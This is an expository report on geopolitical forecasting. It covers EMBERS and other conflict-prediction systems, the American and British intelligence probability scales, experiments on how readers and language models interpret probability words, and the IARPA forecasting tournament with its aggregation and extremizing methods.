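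*'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, 2014) describes five models running side by side. One searched news, tweets and Facebook pages for calls to protest and identified the date they referred to. Another was a regression that used exchange rates, use of the anonymity network Tor and counts of protest-related words. Two more monitored Twitter for new grievances and for messages that spread from user to user. The fifth projected recent patterns of protest forward. A final stage removed duplicate alerts and suppressed weak ones.

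The testing was much stricter than for the earlier systems, because the forecasts were about events that had not yet happened and outsiders scored them. Analysts at MITRE, a non-profit research contractor, compiled a monthly list of protests from newspapers and matched alerts to it. Each match earned up to four points, one each for the date, place, type of event and population. *EMBERS at 4 years* (Muthiah, Butler and colleagues, 2016) compares the results with IARPA's targets for the third year.

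| Measure | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average lead time | 7 days | 9.76 days |
| Precision (share of alerts that matched a protest) | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Recall (share of protests that matched an alert) | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Quality of the match, out of 4 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Probability score (1 minus the Brier score) | 0.85 | 0.88 |

This is a good record, but CNAS's *Getting it Righter, Faster* (2017) overstated it by crediting EMBERS with "near-perfect accuracy" in predicting occurrences. The basic matching rules were also generous. An alert could count if a protest took place in the same country within seven days of the predicted date. Lead time was measured to the newspaper report, not to the protest itself, so an alert issued after a protest had begun could still "beat the news". A simple model that assumed protests would continue at the previous three months' rate is therefore a better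 yardstick. EMBERS beat it by about 0.4 points of quality under the basic rules, and by a full point when the predicted and actual locations also had to be within 300 kilometres of each other. The two did about equally well in ordinary months, and EMBERS's advantage came in months of unusual unrest.

EMBERS's probabilities were less impressive than its alerts. If 87 percent of alerts matched a protest, giving every alert a probability of 87 percent would have scored 1 − (0.87 × 0.13), or about 0.89, slightly better than EMBERS. Nobody knew that success rate beforehand, and alerts with higher probabilities did come true more often, but most of EMBERS's score reflected the alerts' overall success rate.

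EMBERS did best on protests that people had announced. During the mass demonstrations in Brazil in June 2013, about 68 percent of its alerts came from the model that looked for calls to protest. EMBERS captured the growth of the movement but missed its beginning, which a rise in bus fares had set off. In December 2014 it missed the size of a protest in Mexico, perhaps because the software could not read "#1Dmx" as a date. In March 2015 it underestimated huge protests in Brazil after the developers had installed a new date-reading tool and adapted its Spanish rules to Portuguese too crudely. The developers could trace such faults because EMBERS kept an audit trail from each alert back to the messages and models behind it.

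### What analysts and commands did with the forecasts

ICEWS has the clearest record of use inside government. Users at the Pacific and Southern Commands tried it in 2010 and 2011, and Lockheed Martin, which coordinated the project, began moving parts of it into a planning network at US Strategic Command. AFCEA's *Data Analytics Programs Help Predict Global Unrest*, which relies largely on a Lockheed manager, reports that the system grew to cover 177 countries, became an established Pentagon programme and led to a classified version. The manager's main example was Paraguay, whose president lost office in a surprise impeachment in June 2012, three months after a forecast that a domestic crisis might occur. One correct forecast proves little unless the reader also knows the probability and how many other countries received similar warnings. None of this shows that a commander acted differently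 because of a forecast.

Analysts in several branches of government told the EMBERS developers that they used the system's alerts in two ways. Some wanted as many alerts as possible, including false alarms, and sifted them with their usual methods. Others wanted only the most reliable alerts, as data for questions such as whether disruptions in oil markets led to unrest in Venezuela. Both groups used the alerts in their own analysis, which is a more modest use than forecasting events for a president.

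The task force's forecasts were hard to use because they were based on conditions that change slowly. Its model was still 75 percent accurate with data from four years before an outbreak, and only slightly more accurate than usual with data from the year before. It could identify fragile countries but gave little indication of when one would break down. A country's infant mortality and type of government usually change little from year to year, so an official would see many of the same countries on each new list and probably already knew most of them. The scores also did not show whether a particular president was losing the loyalty of his army.

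The model was also little help in deciding what to do. Infant mortality may predict instability because it reflects poverty and weak government. If so, a vaccination campaign would lower the predicted risk without making a coup less likely. Goldstone and colleagues hoped that governments could at least reform their political institutions. But their results suggested that such reform could be risky, since full autocracies and full democracies were the safest regimes, and a country moving from one to the other often passes through the dangerous types in between.

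An experienced analyst might also disagree with the model. Goldstone wrote guidance for the US Institute of Peace on combining models with analysts' judgment, starting from the problem that decision-makers often have no sound way to choose between them. An analyst can at least defend her view by describing what has changed in the country, but the only explanation for a regression's estimate is its weights. Later forecasting contests tested what people do when they see a model's estimate beside their own.

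### Conflict models in 2025 and 2026

Current models make more detailed forecasts than the task force did. The most prominent open one is VIEWS, the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System, whose developers include researchers in Uppsala and Oslo. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition to predict the number of deaths in armed conflict and the uncertainty of each prediction. *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024), one of the entries, explains that the competition, which received money from the German foreign ministry, required teams to forecast deaths for every country and month from July 2024 to June 2025 before the outcomes were known. A probability for each possible death toll is more useful than a yes-or-no warning because a relief agency can prepare for the worst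 outcomes in the range.

Companies are selling forecasts too. Fortune's *Wall Street is gaining access to new catastrophe models* (2026) describes natural-disaster modellers adapting their methods to war for investors, banks and insurers. In late October 2026, Redpoint Advisors launched Rift, an AI tool that estimates a country's risk of conflict and protest, and hopes to sell it to US federal agencies, according to Intelligence Online's *IA prédictive* (2026). In April 2025, *AI For Strategic Warning*, by the Washington think tank SCSP, found that no AI system could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints, but language models have become much better forecasters since then.

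Statistical models still rely heavily on the recent past. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) notes that the strongest predictors of conflict are consistently where and when earlier fighting took place. The models are therefore better at predicting that a war will continue than that a new one will start, and they can also produce false alarms. *The geometry of conflict* (2026), which presents a competitor to VIEWS, compares the two models' forecasts for small squares of territory along the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023. VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 squares, in a pattern that closely followed the previous year's fighting, while the competitor predicted that many in eight. Only seven squares had more than seven deaths, so at least 12 of VIEWS's 19 predictions were false alarms. An example chosen by a rival is weak evidence about VIEWS as a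 whole, though this kind of error is familiar.

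## Official probability scales after the Iraq war

After DIA dropped its percentages, American analysts mostly went back to choosing their own words to express probability. In 1984, during a dispute over an estimate of Soviet chemical weapons, an interagency committee drew up a table that matched phrases to ranges of probability. But the National Intelligence University describes the efforts of those decades as sporadic. Congress acted only after the September 11 attacks and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. Its 2004 intelligence reform act required reviews of whether reports "properly caveat and express uncertainties or confidence in analytic judgments".

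ODNI issued the first version of ICD 203 in 2007 to carry out this mandate. The directive required analysts to give a level of confidence and explain it, but did not define confidence or distinguish it from probability. Agencies wrote conflicting definitions, and senior readers complained about sentences that mixed the two ideas. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, a deputy director of national intelligence, told the National Intelligence Council and those writing the President's Daily Brief to put confidence and probability in separate statements. The January 2015 revision of ICD 203 applied this rule to the whole intelligence community and set out a compulsory list of probability terms. *Words or numbers?* (Dhami and Mandel, 2021) reports that virtually all the intelligence organisations that adopted policies on probability after the Iraq war chose a fixed list of words tied to ranges of numbers.

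### The American and British scales

Britain's Defence Intelligence developed a "yardstick" of this kind in the early 2000s, according to a UK government news story. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), a post created in 2005, now maintains it for a profession of more than 1,700 analysts. The table compares ODNI's bands with those in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

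| ICD 203 terms | Range | PHIA term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | about 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | about 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | about 40% to below 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | about 55–75% |
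| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | about 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | about 95% to below 100% |

The American and British scales differ most in the middle. An estimate of 42 percent is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one, and a minister would probably react differently to the two phrases. The British scale also has no term for exactly 50 percent, while the American one has a term for even chances. The word "likely" is a further problem for allies who share reports, because NATO's scale, which *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* reproduces, uses it for anything from 60 to 90 percent. A forecast of 85 percent is therefore "likely" at NATO and "very likely" in the United States.

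The British scale also has gaps. Read literally, it has no term for 25 of the whole percentages from 1 to 99, including 22 and 77. The guidance does not explicitly explain the gaps, but the bands make sense for an analyst who thinks in steps of five points, since every multiple of five except 50 has a term. They also fit the UK government's stated aims of avoiding an impression of excessive precision and matching the average reader's understanding of each word. Few people could say whether 22 percent is "unlikely" or "highly unlikely", and the scale leaves 22 percent without a term. The American bands have no gaps, but they share endpoints, so an estimate of exactly 80 percent is both "likely" and "very likely".

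### How readers interpret the words

In 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the planned invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs about a 30 percent chance of success. In their written report, they told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance", which he took to mean favourable odds. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) retells the story as an example of the harm vague wording can do. An official scale would have helped Kennedy only if he had known or looked up what its words meant.

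Most readers don't look up the official definitions of probability terms. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues gave people sentences from reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, with a link to the panel's table of terms, and participants opened the table about one time in eight. For *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues ran a similar experiment with ICD 203. They showed 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian, eight sentences each from American intelligence reports. One was about the situation in Afghanistan, which "will very likely continue to deteriorate". Participants then gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability they thought the writers had meant.

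One group saw only the words. A second could click through to the table, and a third could hover over a word to see its range. A fourth group saw the range in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

| Format | Overlap with official range | Overlap, rescored | Best estimate inside official range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words alone | 32% | 51% | 59% |
| Link to table | 39% | 60% | 64% |
| Range on hovering | 40% | 60% | 65% |
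| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% | 82% |

The scoring method in the first column of results penalizes readers who interpret a term narrowly. A reader who takes "likely" to mean 60 to 75 percent is entirely within the official range of 55 to 80 percent, but scores only 60 percent because the reader's range is narrower. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, therefore rescored the answers by the share of each reader's range that lay inside the official one. The scores rose, but brackets still scored far higher than every other format. A linked table, the format closest to what agencies use now, scored only about nine points higher than the words alone. Only 47 percent of the people who had the link ever clicked on it, usually for two of the eight sentences.

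"Unlikely" was the most problematic term in both analyses. Readers disagreed more about the negative terms than the positive ones, which poses a difficulty for agencies that often write about improbable disasters.

These participants were members of the public, and an official who reads intelligence every day may do better. The evidence on professionals is thinner but not very reassuring. Irwin and Mandel (2022), in *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence*, included 41 intelligence analysts in one of two experiments. They asked for a best estimate of what "likely" and "unlikely" meant and, after some other tasks, for the upper and lower limits. About a quarter of the analysts contradicted themselves, as did more than half of the non-experts. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*,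 set new ranges based on how people use the terms. For intelligence, they drew these from a small group of Canadian analysts. Readers understood the new ranges better than the official ones. Wintle and colleagues later found a closer match between ICD 203 and ordinary usage in their larger sample, so agencies may need to change the American bands less than the way they present them.

A reader who sees "likely [55–80%]" may take the range as the analyst's own uncertainty about the event, when it is only the official scale's definition of "likely". The analyst might have had 75 to 85 percent in mind. Mandel and Irwin suggest dropping the word and printing the analyst's own range. They base this partly on their experiment with 1,202 people, in which ranges, with or without words, produced better agreement than words alone (Mandel and Irwin, 2023).

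*Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) found that verbal probabilities conveyed an implicit recommendation more clearly than they conveyed a probability, while numbers did the reverse. "There is some chance the convoy will get through" sounds like a reason to send it, and "it is doubtful" sounds like a reason not to, though both could describe the same 30 percent chance. This is a good reason for intelligence analysts to use numbers, since their profession's rules forbid them to argue for a policy.

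Analysts have been slower than their readers to want numerical probabilities. In the Irwin and Mandel experiments, most non-experts preferred numbers and the analysts were about evenly divided, although most people in both groups thought numbers were more informative. A Canadian intelligence unit overcame similar resistance between 2004 and 2011 by printing odds after the words, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Its staff worried at first that readers would think someone had calculated the figures. The unit's Alan Barnes, whose account Wintle and colleagues summarise, reports that the staff got used to the numbers and paid closer attention to their judgments as a result.

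### What rounding costs

Even a reader who knows the scale by heart loses information, because each word covers many probabilities. Suppose that an event has a true probability of 80 percent. An analyst who knows this writes "likely", and the reader takes the middle of the band, 67.5 percent. The expected Brier score rises by the square of the difference:

(0.80 − 0.675)² ≈ 0.016

That raises the expected score from 0.16 to about 0.176, a tenth worse. This is the worst case for the band, since 80 percent is at its edge. Had the analyst chosen "very likely", which ICD 203 also allows at 80 percent, the reader would have read it as 87.5 percent and the expected score would have risen by about 0.006.

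Friedman and colleagues measured how much accuracy is typically lost when forecasts are rounded to probability bands. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers had made in an IARPA tournament between 2011 and 2015, on questions such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a given date. They moved each forecast to the midpoint of its band and recalculated the Brier scores question by question. They did this with ICD 203's bands, with seven equal bands like those the National Intelligence Council was still using in 2017, and with cruder schemes. One of these had three bands, for low, moderate and high confidence. Another had two, for phrases such as "we judge", which show only that the writer thinks something is probably true.

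| Rounded to | Average increase in Brier score, all forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| ICD 203's seven bands | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal bands | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Three equal bands | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| Two equal bands | 31.4% | 562.0% |

The official scale reduces ordinary forecasters' accuracy very slightly. The large percentage losses for superforecasters can be misleading because their scores were often already close to zero. A forecaster who gives 2 percent to an event that does not happen scores 0.0004. With only two bands, that forecast becomes 25 percent and scores 0.0625, more than 150 times as much. Under ICD 203, the median loss for superforecasters was only 1.7 percent.

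The seven bands of ICD 203 do much better for superforecasters than seven equal bands because the end bands are narrow. A forecast of 2 percent is rounded to about 3 percent under ICD 203 but to about 7 percent with equal bands. For the best forecasters, most of the value of precision is therefore near 0 and 100 percent, where the difference between a remote danger and a merely improbable one can decide whether a government prepares for it.

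The study has limits. Forecasters in the tournament gave only numbers, so the researchers had to assume that someone with 63 percent in mind would have picked the right term. The forecasts looked 76 days ahead on average, and none concerned present facts, such as whether a suspected site contains a reactor.

The study probably understates what words cost, because it assumes that every reader takes the midpoint. In the experiment by Wintle and colleagues, the average best estimate for "likely" was 73 percent, with a standard deviation of 13 points. The average penalty over a group of readers is the squared error of their average plus the variance of their answers. For a true probability of 80 percent, that gives

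(0.80 − 0.73)² + 0.13² ≈ 0.005 + 0.017 = 0.022

This is higher than the 0.016 from the midpoint, even though the average reader was closer to the truth. Disagreement among readers causes more error here than rounding does. Printing a number would remove that disagreement, but redrawing the bands would not.

### The case for broader bands

The official British reason for using words is that most intelligence judgments do not come from quantitative data, so a figure such as 55 percent would look too precise. The US National Intelligence Council gave a similar reason in 2007, writing that precise ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". In his textbook on intelligence, Mark Lowenthal asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction". But a subjective probability expresses conviction, and the tournament data suggest that differences in conviction carry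 information.

In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst proposes replacing the seven bands with four, one of which is "possible", for 30 to 50 percent. He argues that analysts would find four easier to use and would use them more often. He has written and edited thousands of assessments, and says that "a tiny percentage used the ICD 203 framework".

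It isn't clear what he counts as using the scale. He also says that analysts often write "likely" and "unlikely", which are ICD 203 terms, and the directive does not require percentages in the text. Still, there is evidence that even prominent reports neglect the scale. The intelligence community's 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the US presidential election printed a list of fourteen probability terms, but Friedman and colleagues point out that its key judgments used none of them. Instead, the CIA and FBI stated high confidence that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, and the National Security Agency stated moderate confidence. Readers could not tell from this how probable any of the agencies thought it was that he had.

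Some of the tournament data support him too. For each forecaster, Friedman and colleagues looked for the smallest number of bands at which rounding caused no statistically detectable loss of accuracy. Superforecasters averaged 11.3 bands, but the paper's regressions imply fewer than four for an ordinary forecaster of average skill. That second figure is probably too low, because many people made too few forecasts for small losses to show up. Coarser bands can also help overconfident forecasters. When the researchers rounded ordinary forecasters' most extreme estimates to seven equal bands, the median score improved slightly.

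His claim that four bands would be more accurate is much weaker. He complains that the present scale makes analysts distinguish between probabilities five percentage points apart, but only the two end bands are that narrow, and the other five are 10 to 25 points wide. The end bands are also the ones worth keeping. He seems to use "unlikely" for anything below 30 percent. With a single band for that whole range, a reader would take a 2 percent risk for about 15 percent, which would nearly double the expected Brier score, from 0.020 to 0.037. Under ICD 203, the reader would take the same risk for 3 percent, which would barely raise the score.

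"Possible" is also a poor choice. In studies, some readers take it to mean close to zero and others close to 50 percent. Kent kept it off his table of odds for a related reason. An agency that wants a simpler scale could merge the middle bands, keep those at the ends, and print the numbers.

### A German rule for using confidence

Under ICD 203, analysts state probability and confidence separately, and readers have to combine them. In November 2026, *From Outside View to Intelligence Estimate* (Jackisch 2026), a paper from the Methodology Lab of the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, proposed that analysts combine the two before they publish. Jackisch observes that analysts often give too little weight to base rates. His rule starts with the base rate and adjusts it toward the analyst's own probability. The size of the adjustment depends on analytic confidence. Confidence depends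 on the quantity and quality of the evidence, the analyst's expertise, and how predictable this kind of event is.

The simplest formula of this type is

estimate = base rate + *w* × (analyst's probability − base rate)

where *w* runs from 0 for no confidence to 1 for complete confidence. Take a country where coups happen in 5 percent of comparable cases, and an analyst who puts the chance at 45 percent after hearing rumours from the barracks. With illustrative weights of 0.25 for low confidence, 0.5 for moderate and 0.75 for high, the published estimate would be 15, 25 or 35 percent. Jackisch claims no mathematical novelty for the idea and presents it as a rule of tradecraft.

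One attraction of the German rule is that the analyst adjusts the estimate openly and in a known direction. Readers already do something similar, but badly. Irwin and Mandel found that a confidence rating changed where people put the probability more than how wide a range they gave, when it should mainly have affected the width. The danger is double counting, because a reader who sees "25 percent, moderate confidence" may discount the estimate again. A single number also doesn't show whether more information might change it, which an official needs to know before deciding to wait. Publishing the base rate and the analyst's original figure alongside the result would solve much of this.

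The weights are harder to justify. Nobody can show from first principles that moderate confidence should get a weight of 0.5, and the choice of comparable cases can change the base rate considerably. An agency could estimate the right weights from its past forecasts, but only if it had recorded the probabilities and checked the outcomes.

### When a machine gives 63 percent

Suppose that an AI forecaster gives a 63 percent chance that a ceasefire will collapse within a month. An American analyst who adopts this estimate has to use a term from ICD 203, in this case "likely". If a reader interprets the term as the midpoint of its range, 67.5 percent, this adds only (0.675 − 0.63)², or about 0.002, to the expected score. With readers like those in the Wintle experiment, the average interpretation of 73 percent and the disagreement among readers would together add about 0.027, roughly thirteen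 times as much.

The word also hides changes within the range it covers. Software can produce a new forecast every morning. If the figure climbed from 56 to 79 percent over a week, the term would stay "likely" and the official would miss a 23-point shift. If the figure then rose just two more points, to 81, the official would see the term change to "very likely". The British yardstick has no term for 76 to 79 percent, a range the same forecast would pass through.

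A language model might also choose the word, and models do not use these terms quite as people do. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models what probability each of eleven terms stood for. The models put the terms in the same order as people do but generally gave them higher probabilities, averaging about 51 percent for "possible" against 37 for humans. A person who reads a model's "unlikely" will therefore tend to underestimate the probability the model assigned.

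The researchers also gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked separately what number the word meant. On average, GPT-5.5's second number was within 4.5 points of the original, and Claude Haiku 4.5's was within 15. Four of the models, all small, were off by more than 25 points, a larger error than they would have made by answering 50 every time. For the older GPT-4o's ordinary answers to a set of science questions, *"very likely" Means "uncertain"? (2026)* lists a mean probability of 0.71 for "I think" and 0.355 for "very likely", though some of these phrases may have been rare. An agency can avoid this problem by having the model output a number and looking up the term in a fixed table.

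Better still, the analyst can print the number. ICD 203 requires the term but does not forbid a figure beside it, so "likely (about 60 percent)" would comply. Rounding 63 to 60 adds less than 0.001 to the expected Brier score, and the last digit probably means little. Even the superforecasters' 11 bands were about nine points wide, and an agency would have to test a machine's own record to learn whether it can make finer distinctions. The analyst should file the exact 63 with the date and the wording of the question, so that someone can score it when the month is over.

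## The IARPA forecasting tournament, 2010–2015

DIA published percentages for several years in the 1970s without consistently checking their accuracy. In 2010 IARPA launched Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), a programme that scored every forecast it collected. According to IARPA's programme page, the goal was to "dramatically enhance the accuracy, precision, and timeliness" of intelligence forecasts through better ways to collect, weight and combine the judgments of many analysts.

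The agencies had been badly wrong about Iraq, and research on political experts was discouraging. For a book published in 2005, Philip Tetlock had collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts and found that they were overconfident and struggled to beat simple statistical models. But Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, point out that the book measured how experts usually perform. The experts had no public winners to compete with, and they took part only after Tetlock promised them anonymity. A tournament could show how well people forecast when they are trying to win.

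### Five teams and a control group

IARPA funded five teams of researchers, which recruited their own volunteers and chose their own methods. The intelligence community wrote the questions, about 100 a year, on subjects such as oil prices, clashes between China and Japan, and changes of leadership in Russia and Zimbabwe. One question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 1 January 2012. Every day, each team sent its probabilities to an independent evaluator, who calculated their Brier scores once the outcomes were known. Each day's forecast counted towards the score, so a team that reached the right answer in the first week did much better than one that waited for the news.

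The benchmark was the simple average of forecasts from a control group of volunteers. According to *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, a US government case study, the target was to improve on it by more than 50 percent. If the control group's average scored 0.20, for example, a team had to score below 0.10.

The required accuracy rose each year, and the Good Judgment Project reached the final year's level by the end of the first year, according to Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of 'Superforecasters'*. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the project. Tetlock and colleagues report that over the first two years its best method beat the control group's average by 60 percent and the other teams by 40 percent. The government case study puts the final margin over the benchmark at more than 70 percent. IARPA stopped funding the other four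 teams after the second year, and the project competed against control groups for the last two years, according to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*.

These margins do not show how much better the project was than the agencies, because they are measured against an average of volunteers' forecasts, and the tournament did not score any National Intelligence Estimates. Such an average is still a respectable benchmark, since individual errors partly cancel out. The project also reported that its best method was on the right side of 50 percent in 86 percent of its daily forecasts. This is less impressive than it sounds, because many questions were about whether something would change by a certain date, and a forecaster who always expected no change would also have been on the right side of most of them.

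### Training, teams and superforecasters

The Good Judgment Project ran experiments on its own volunteers while it competed. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years, which covered 199 questions. The volunteers needed a bachelor's degree and received $150 to $250 a year regardless of accuracy. The project randomly assigned them to receive training or not, and to work alone, in a team or in a prediction market. In a prediction market, people trade contracts on an event, and the price serves as the event's probability.

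The main form of training took about 45 minutes. It taught forecasters to start from base rates drawn from more than one set of comparable cases, to average estimates from polls, models and experts, and to watch for overconfidence. Trained forecasters had Brier scores 10 to 12 percent better than untrained ones in the first two years, and 6 to 7 percent better in the last two. The improvement was modest, but unusually large for such short training.

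Teams that exchanged news articles and criticised one another's reasoning on a website did better than people working alone. Tetlock and colleagues put the gain from teams or markets at roughly 10 percent. There had been a serious argument against teams, because people who work alone make independent errors, which tend to cancel out in an average, while a group can talk itself into a shared mistake. *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick* found that more cooperative teams were more accurate, as were teams that reasoned explicitly about probabilities.

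After the first year, the project took its 60 best performers, about the top 2 percent, and put them in five elite teams. These were the first superforecasters. Some experts whom the project consulted expected them to slip back towards the average, as people do when they have won by luck. They improved instead. The table shows the second year's scores on questions that were open for at least a month. (The project used Brier's original formula, so these figures are half the published ones.)

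| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, trained | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| Team, untrained | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| Team, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

In the first week, untrained people working alone scored barely better than 0.25, the score for always answering 50 percent. Superforecasters were slightly more accurate in the first week than that group was in the last week, when forecasters had much more information.

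Superforecasters also worked much harder, making an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, found that how often people updated their forecasts predicted accuracy better than any other behavior. The better forecasters also tended to be more intelligent, to know more about politics and to look for evidence against their own views. Failing to update hurt accuracy, since people who declared an outcome certain in the first fifth of a question's open period were right only about 70 percent of the time.

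It is hard to say how much of the superforecasters' success came from talent, because they also had a flattering title and excellent teammates. Tetlock and colleagues concede that they don't know how ordinary forecasters would have done with the same title. An agency that wanted its own superforecasters would also need time to find them. Popular Science describes a smaller study that followed 314 people for nine months and identified two.

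### Did the forecasters choose easy questions?

Volunteers could choose which questions to answer and when. A person's score on a question covered only the days after their first forecast, so someone who joined a week before the deadline avoided the earlier days, when forecasting was hardest. Hauenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, reanalysed the data with a statistical model that separates forecasting ability from these choices. The benefits of teams and training shrank or largely disappeared, and in some cases reversed. The researchers also found that strategic choices helped to distinguish superforecasters from everyone else, which makes it difficult to identify why superforecasters were accurate.

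In *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*, Mellers replies that choosing questions and timing forecasts are skills a good forecaster needs. The original study had also partly allowed for the problem by comparing people with others who answered the same question, and the effects survived when it adjusted for the date of the first forecast and the number of updates. The table gives her some support on teams, which were ahead even in the first week, but less on training, which did not improve the teams' first-week scores.

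Mellers has proposed a joint experiment to settle the dispute, in which everyone would answer the same questions during the same period. The result matters to intelligence agencies because they would benefit from analysts who update promptly, but not from analysts who do well by skipping questions that look difficult, since agencies assign the questions.

### How the project combined forecasts

The winning formula gave more weight to people who had been accurate before or who updated often, and it discounted old forecasts. It then averaged the forecasts and pushed the result away from 50 percent, a step known as extremizing. One version, which Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) describe in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, works with log-odds, the logarithm of the odds:

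log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Suppose that three forecasters with equal weights give an event probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8.

| | Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 0.60 | 1.50 | 0.41 |
| Second forecaster | 0.70 | 2.33 | 0.85 |
| Third forecaster | 0.80 | 4.00 | 1.39 |
| Average of the log-odds | 0.71 | 2.41 | 0.88 |
| Average, doubled | 0.85 | 5.81 | 1.76 |

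The combined forecast is 85 percent, higher than any of the three people gave. Multiplying the log-odds by a factor *a* is the same as applying the formula

*t* = *p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ)

to the averaged probability *p*. Here *a* is 2.

To see why this is justified, suppose the three forecasters all started from even odds and then each read a different report. By the odds rule that the CIA tested in the 1960s, the first report must have had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the second 2.33 and the third 4. If the reports were independent, someone who had read all three would multiply these ratios and get odds of 14 to 1, or 93 percent. The average of 71 percent is too low because each forecaster was properly cautious, having not read the other two reports.

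If all three had read the same report and disagreed only about its strength, there would be no independent evidence to multiply, and the average would be about right. The best value of *a* in this example is 3 when the forecasters share no information and 1 when they share all of it, so doubling is a compromise between the two.

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives this argument and a second one. A forecaster who should say 99 percent can err upwards by only one point but downwards by many, so errors pull a simple average of probabilities towards 50 percent. Averaging log-odds largely avoids this problem, but it does not correct for the information each forecaster lacks.

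In the tournament's first year, the best extremizing factor for simple averages was 3.08 for people who rated themselves less expert on a question and 2.43 for those who rated themselves more expert, presumably because the second group believed they were missing less information. Extremizing reduced the first group's Brier score by 29 percent and the second's by 21 percent, which left the less expert group slightly ahead. Baron and colleagues chose these factors after the outcomes were known, so the figures somewhat overstate the method's benefit, though the project also did well with its live forecasts.

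Extremizing can easily make a forecast worse. The forecast closer to the true probability has the better expected Brier score, so moving from 0.71 to 0.85 helps only if such events happen more than 78 percent of the time. Baron and colleagues found some cases in which the best extremizing factor was below 1, presumably because the forecasters were already overconfident. Analysts in one office who read the same cables also have little to gain from extremizing, since their agreement adds less evidence than it seems to.

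Low base rates cause a different problem. Suppose an event happens in 10 percent of comparable cases, and three forecasters each find a separate reason for alarm and say 30 percent. Doubling the log-odds lowers the forecast to 16 percent, although all the new evidence suggests the event is more likely. If the reasons are independent, the odds rule gives 86 percent. The remedy is to push the forecast away from the base rate instead of away from 50 percent.

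*Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* tested extremizing on 899 questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Averaging the log-odds, with more weight on recent forecasts, gave a Brier score of 0.116. Pushing the result away from 50 percent improved the score to 0.111, and pushing it away from 36 percent, the share of events that happened, improved it to 0.106. Even though the 36 percent base rate was known only in hindsight, both gains were much smaller than those in the tournament's first year, so an agency should not assume that an extremizing factor fitted to one crowd will suit another.

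Tetlock and colleagues credit their algorithms with a 35 percent improvement over simple averaging, a larger gain than they credit to training or teams. Eva Chen, who worked for one of the losing teams and later joined the winners, told Popular Science that her old team had concentrated on clever mathematics, while Good Judgment had worked on its people first. These accounts are compatible, because a formula that weights forecasters by past accuracy needs people who stay long enough to have a record. According to the government case study, four of the five teams had trouble recruiting and keeping forecasters.

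### Bayesian networks in 2026

IARPA (2017) published the project's data, and researchers are still trying to improve on the project's methods. Martin (2026), in *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks*, used 694,442 of the forecasts, on 303 yes-or-no questions. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows join variables that depend on one another, with a table of probabilities for each variable. Martin's networks estimated whether an event would happen using one person's forecast and how far it was from the group's combined forecast. Some versions also used the time remaining and the person's past accuracy.

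Martin expected the more complex networks to beat the combined forecast, but they did not. Their best discrimination score was 0.94 (guessing would score 0.5), while the combined forecast scored 0.985. Networks that learned how the clues were related did no better than networks that treated them as independent, and the extra information about timing and past accuracy did not help either.

The comparison put the networks at a disadvantage, because they had to sort every forecast into a few broad bands. It also cannot show whether extremizing works, because this measure of discrimination depends only on the order of the forecasts, and pushing them all outward by the same rule leaves that order unchanged. The result is better evidence for pooling and weighting many people's forecasts, which Martin's combined forecast did before extremizing.

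### The claim about classified information

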